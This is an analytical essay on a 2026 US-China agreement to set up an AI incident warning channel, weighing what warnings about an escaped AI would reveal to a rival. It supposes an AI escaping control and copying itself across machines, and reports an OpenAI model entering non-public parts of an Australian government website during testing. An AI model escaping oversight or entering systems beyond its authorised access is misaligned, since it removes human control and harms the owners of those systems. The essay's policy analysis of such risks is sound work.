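State A can warn State B that a dangerous AI is loose without lending it any chips. A warning takes minutes to send and requires no data centre inspection afterwards. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, while the United States was still keeping its most advanced chips from China. That suggests warnings are easier to share than tools. But A can choose how much detail to include, and the details that would help B most are often those A least wants B to have.

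### What a warning contains

Suppose one of A's AI systems escapes and copies itself to other machines, with the number of copies doubling every six hours. One copy becomes 256 after two days and 4,096 after three, so B faces a sixteenth as many copies if it starts to act a day sooner. A brief warning sent at once may therefore be more useful than a thorough report a week later.

To act on the warning, B would want to know which system has escaped, how it behaves, what it exploited and how A noticed it.

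| What A reports | What B can do with it | What B learns about A |
|---|---|---|
| Which system escaped | Search for copies and estimate what they can do | How advanced A's models are, and that A lost control of one |
| How it behaved | Watch for the same pattern and protect likely targets | What A had trained or tested the system to do |
| What it exploited | Repair the same flaw | Which of A's own networks may still have the flaw |
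| How A noticed | Look for the same signs in its own records | What A's sensors can see, and what they probably miss |

An unrepaired flaw is the closest of these to a weapon. A can sometimes tell B which update to install or which connections to block without describing the flaw. A can also leave out how it detected the AI. B can block a list of internet addresses without knowing how A found them, but it will then miss any copy of the AI that uses other addresses. The AI's abilities are harder to hide. If A reports that the AI got through a large bank's defences in an hour, B learns roughly how good A's models are.

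B may also not believe a short warning. Suppose B finds an intruder coming from A's networks and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A sent it on purpose. A then says that the intruder is a runaway AI. If A would always say this after a real accident, but also in half of its deliberate attacks, the chance of an accident rises only from 20 to 33 per cent. If A would lie in only a tenth of its attacks, the chance rises to 71 per cent. A could make its story more believable by adding details that an attacker would want to hide, such as which machines the intruder is operating from, so the most believable warnings are likely to be the ones that reveal most about A.

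A warning channel could also make an intrusion that arrives without a warning look less like an accident. If A never lies but notices only half of its accidents, the chance that such an intrusion is an accident falls from 20 per cent without a channel to 11 per cent with one. This could matter in practice, because OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion came days after the victim's own.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

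American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they announced no agreement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment raised few worries about relative gains because neither side had to reveal or hand over anything, but neither could check from outside whether the other was keeping it.

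Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it then, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two AI powers should work together to develop and govern the technology. In June Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the American side of the talks, told a New York audience that the greatest risk from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) quoted him as saying in the same speech that China was willing to discuss AI because America was in the lead (*美财长大放厥词*, 2026).

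In early September Bessent was still warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). On 20 September he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. They did not discuss chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive and presented them as part of trade consultations.

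Four days later, with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Roytburg points out that Trump's treasury secretary was proposing a formal channel that same week. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to establish a dialogue and a channel.

The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table compares the two texts and adds what officials said later.

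| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| **What the channel is for** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| **Purpose of the dialogue** | To guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings | To prevent the misuse and abuse of AI |
| **Expected agenda for November** | Testing models before release, keeping humans in command, and incident alerts | Risks and benefits in general |
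| **Result of the Shenzhen meeting** | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should communicate more about safety risks and keep AI under human control |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not only for systems far beyond human ability. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Chinese texts mostly still use "AI". An exception is Yang and Wang's report of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), which uses the American term when it lists the areas where Trump wanted more cooperation. Two governments that have not agreed on a name for the technology have probably not agreed on what counts as an incident either, although the difference may only be one of vocabulary.

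China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the purpose in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). People misuse and abuse AI, but an AI may escape without anyone intending it. Xi's remarks covered both, since he told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

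The American account of the Shenzhen result comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he was right, the leaders extended the 2024 commitment from nuclear weapons to all military uses of AI. But Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include this commitment. The two presidents also disagreed publicly about how much to cooperate (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

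### Whether the channel works

In September the two governments agreed to establish a channel. On 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something he expected, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is open, and neither has published a rule requiring either side to report anything.

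Bessent also changed his description of what the channel would cover. In September he said incidents that could threaten national security, but in November he said serious incidents involving a country's own models. Under the later wording, A would report that its own AI had escaped but would not have to share what it knew about an AI of unknown origin. The players in RAND's Los Angeles exercise at first faced an AI of unknown origin, which is when a rival's information would have been most useful to them.

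A recent accident shows how hard it would be to decide which incidents rivals must report to each other. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics in June, during internal training and testing. It found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the website had been Chinese, it would be unclear whether Washington had to report the incident, because the harm was slight but the model had entered a foreign government's system without permission. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

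Earlier channels between the United States and China give mixed grounds for hope. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2015 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for cyber incidents and to review how quickly and how well each side answered requests for help. emptywheel's *Obama and Xi set up a red cyberphone* (2015) quotes the White House text, which called for a meeting by the end of that year and two a year after that. Regular reviews like this would give officials a reason to keep answering, but neither government has announced any for AI.

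The United States and Russia instead decided to send questions about cyber incidents over the existing links between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, according to a joint statement published by The American Presidency Project. The centers date from 1987 and were already staffed day and night. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

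In September the American and Chinese armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported alongside the AI channel. An AI incident might first look like a military one, so officials on each line would need to know what had already been said on the other.

### What each side hopes to learn

One argument for talking to China is about relative gains. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, who thinks the talks help Washington see where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed. A country that refuses to talk, she said, loses the ability to understand the other's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

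This could persuade an American who distrusts China to support the talks, but Chinese officials can read it too. If they think Americans join the talks mainly to find weaknesses, they have good reason to say little and ask probing questions in return. Sending an incident report would then be risky even if it contained no technical secrets, because it would show where the sender had lost control.

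Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, in their 2025 chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, separate two kinds of interest that Chu's argument combines. The United States and China share an interest in survival, but their interests conflict over how power should be distributed. By that reasoning, the two governments should be able to warn each other of an escaped AI while competing over nearly everything else. But a single warning may both help B survive and reveal to B which of A's laboratories is furthest ahead.

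Other participants in the debate doubt that the two governments see the same danger. In June, Bessent ranked a Chinese lead above every other risk from AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China considers America's "zero sum" thinking the main problem, although he still expects cooperation on some common interests. If each side mostly fears the other, a warning channel is useful mainly for preventing an accidental war. That would still be valuable, but it would require sharing less information than a joint defence against the AI.

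Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a channel can work without strategic trust, because it only requires both sides to accept that they share vulnerabilities. He wants named contacts and agreed categories of incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, in his November speech, said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences but expected them to exchange ways of testing advanced models. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. All three seem to want exchanges in which neither side gains much more than the other.

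Repeated exchanges can also keep the gap small. Suppose each warning is worth 20 to the receiver and 5 to the sender, who benefits because the AI has fewer places to hide. If A sends one warning and gets none back, B gains 15 more than A, and under Grieco's formula A refuses if k is above 0.33. If each sends one, both gain 25 and there is no gap.

| Warnings sent | A's gain | B's gain | A refuses once k exceeds |
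|---|---|---|---|
| One by A, none by B | 5 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Three by A, one by B | 35 | 65 | about 1.17 |
| One by each | 25 | 25 | never |

The middle row may be the most realistic. American companies have published several accounts of their own models' misbehaviour, and a government whose companies disclose more will probably send more warnings. That government might then suspect its rival of hiding incidents, even if the rival had fewer.

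### How competing companies share

Companies that defend computer networks have dealt with similar problems for years. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders attach to reports to show how widely they may be shared. *Doubling down on trusted partnerships* (2024), by ONCD, the White House office for cyber policy, describes the protocol as central to the groups in which security researchers exchange information. It adds that a sender should be able to trust recipients to respect its wishes.

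| Label | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it directly |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

These labels limit who sees a report but not how they use it, so they would work less well between states, for the same reason identity checks would. If A sent B a report marked "Amber+Strict", B's government could truthfully say that the report had stayed inside the organisation, even if the officers who plan cyberattacks had read it.

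The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer comparison, because its founders sold competing products. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec began sharing threat intelligence through it in 2014. Its principles require every member to contribute a minimum amount, so no member can receive intelligence without sharing any. This addresses the uneven exchange in the example above. Members can see who submitted each piece of intelligence, which lets them judge how reliable it is, but they can't see the names of victims or other sensitive data. The companies can still compete on how well their products use the information.

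AI developers have begun to do something similar. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting, which suggests he thought existing arrangements were inadequate.

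In July 2026 the US government also launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies can voluntarily pool their findings. It uses advanced AI to find, confirm and repair software flaws in critical infrastructure. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the Department of War among the agencies that run it. American firms may accept the department's role, but a Chinese firm could hardly report an unrepaired flaw to the American armed forces.

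These arrangements also depend on courts and regulators, which states lack under anarchy. States can therefore copy companies' rules on what members withhold more easily than they can copy companies' confidence that others will follow those rules.

The channel between Washington and Beijing also does not include private companies, as Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out to Lim and Kok. A laboratory would probably notice an escape before its government did. If the laboratory had to persuade officials that the incident was serious, and the officials had to agree on what to tell the other country, the copies in the earlier example could double several times before anyone sent a message.

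### Are warnings easier to share than tools?

The diplomatic record gives the idea some support. The United States proposed a warning channel in its talks with China, while the two sides left chip controls out of the same talks, although China badly wanted access to chips. Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese representative access to Mythos, but Washington was willing to discuss telling China if such a model escaped.

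However, both governments have so far only promised to share warnings, and promising is much easier than sending a warning that embarrasses the sender. A tool has already passed from one side to the other, because Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate its intruder. Z.ai had released that model publicly, just as Hugging Face and OpenAI published accounts of the intrusion that anyone in Beijing could read. Whether something is shared may therefore depend more on its owner's willingness to publish it than on whether it is a warning or a tool. A can't publish everything, though, because attackers and perhaps the AI itself would read about flaws that defenders had not yet repaired.

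There are also good reasons to expect a warning to be easier to share privately. Most of its value to B disappears once B has repaired its machines, whereas a copied model stays useful for months. A can also share one minor incident first and see what B does with the information. These advantages are greatest for a bare alert, which tells B that an AI has escaped and what to block or update, and much smaller for an account of an unrepaired flaw.

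The most revealing test would be an accident that only one government knew about. If Washington or Beijing reported an escape by one of its own models before the other had noticed, it would be giving up a secret it could have kept.
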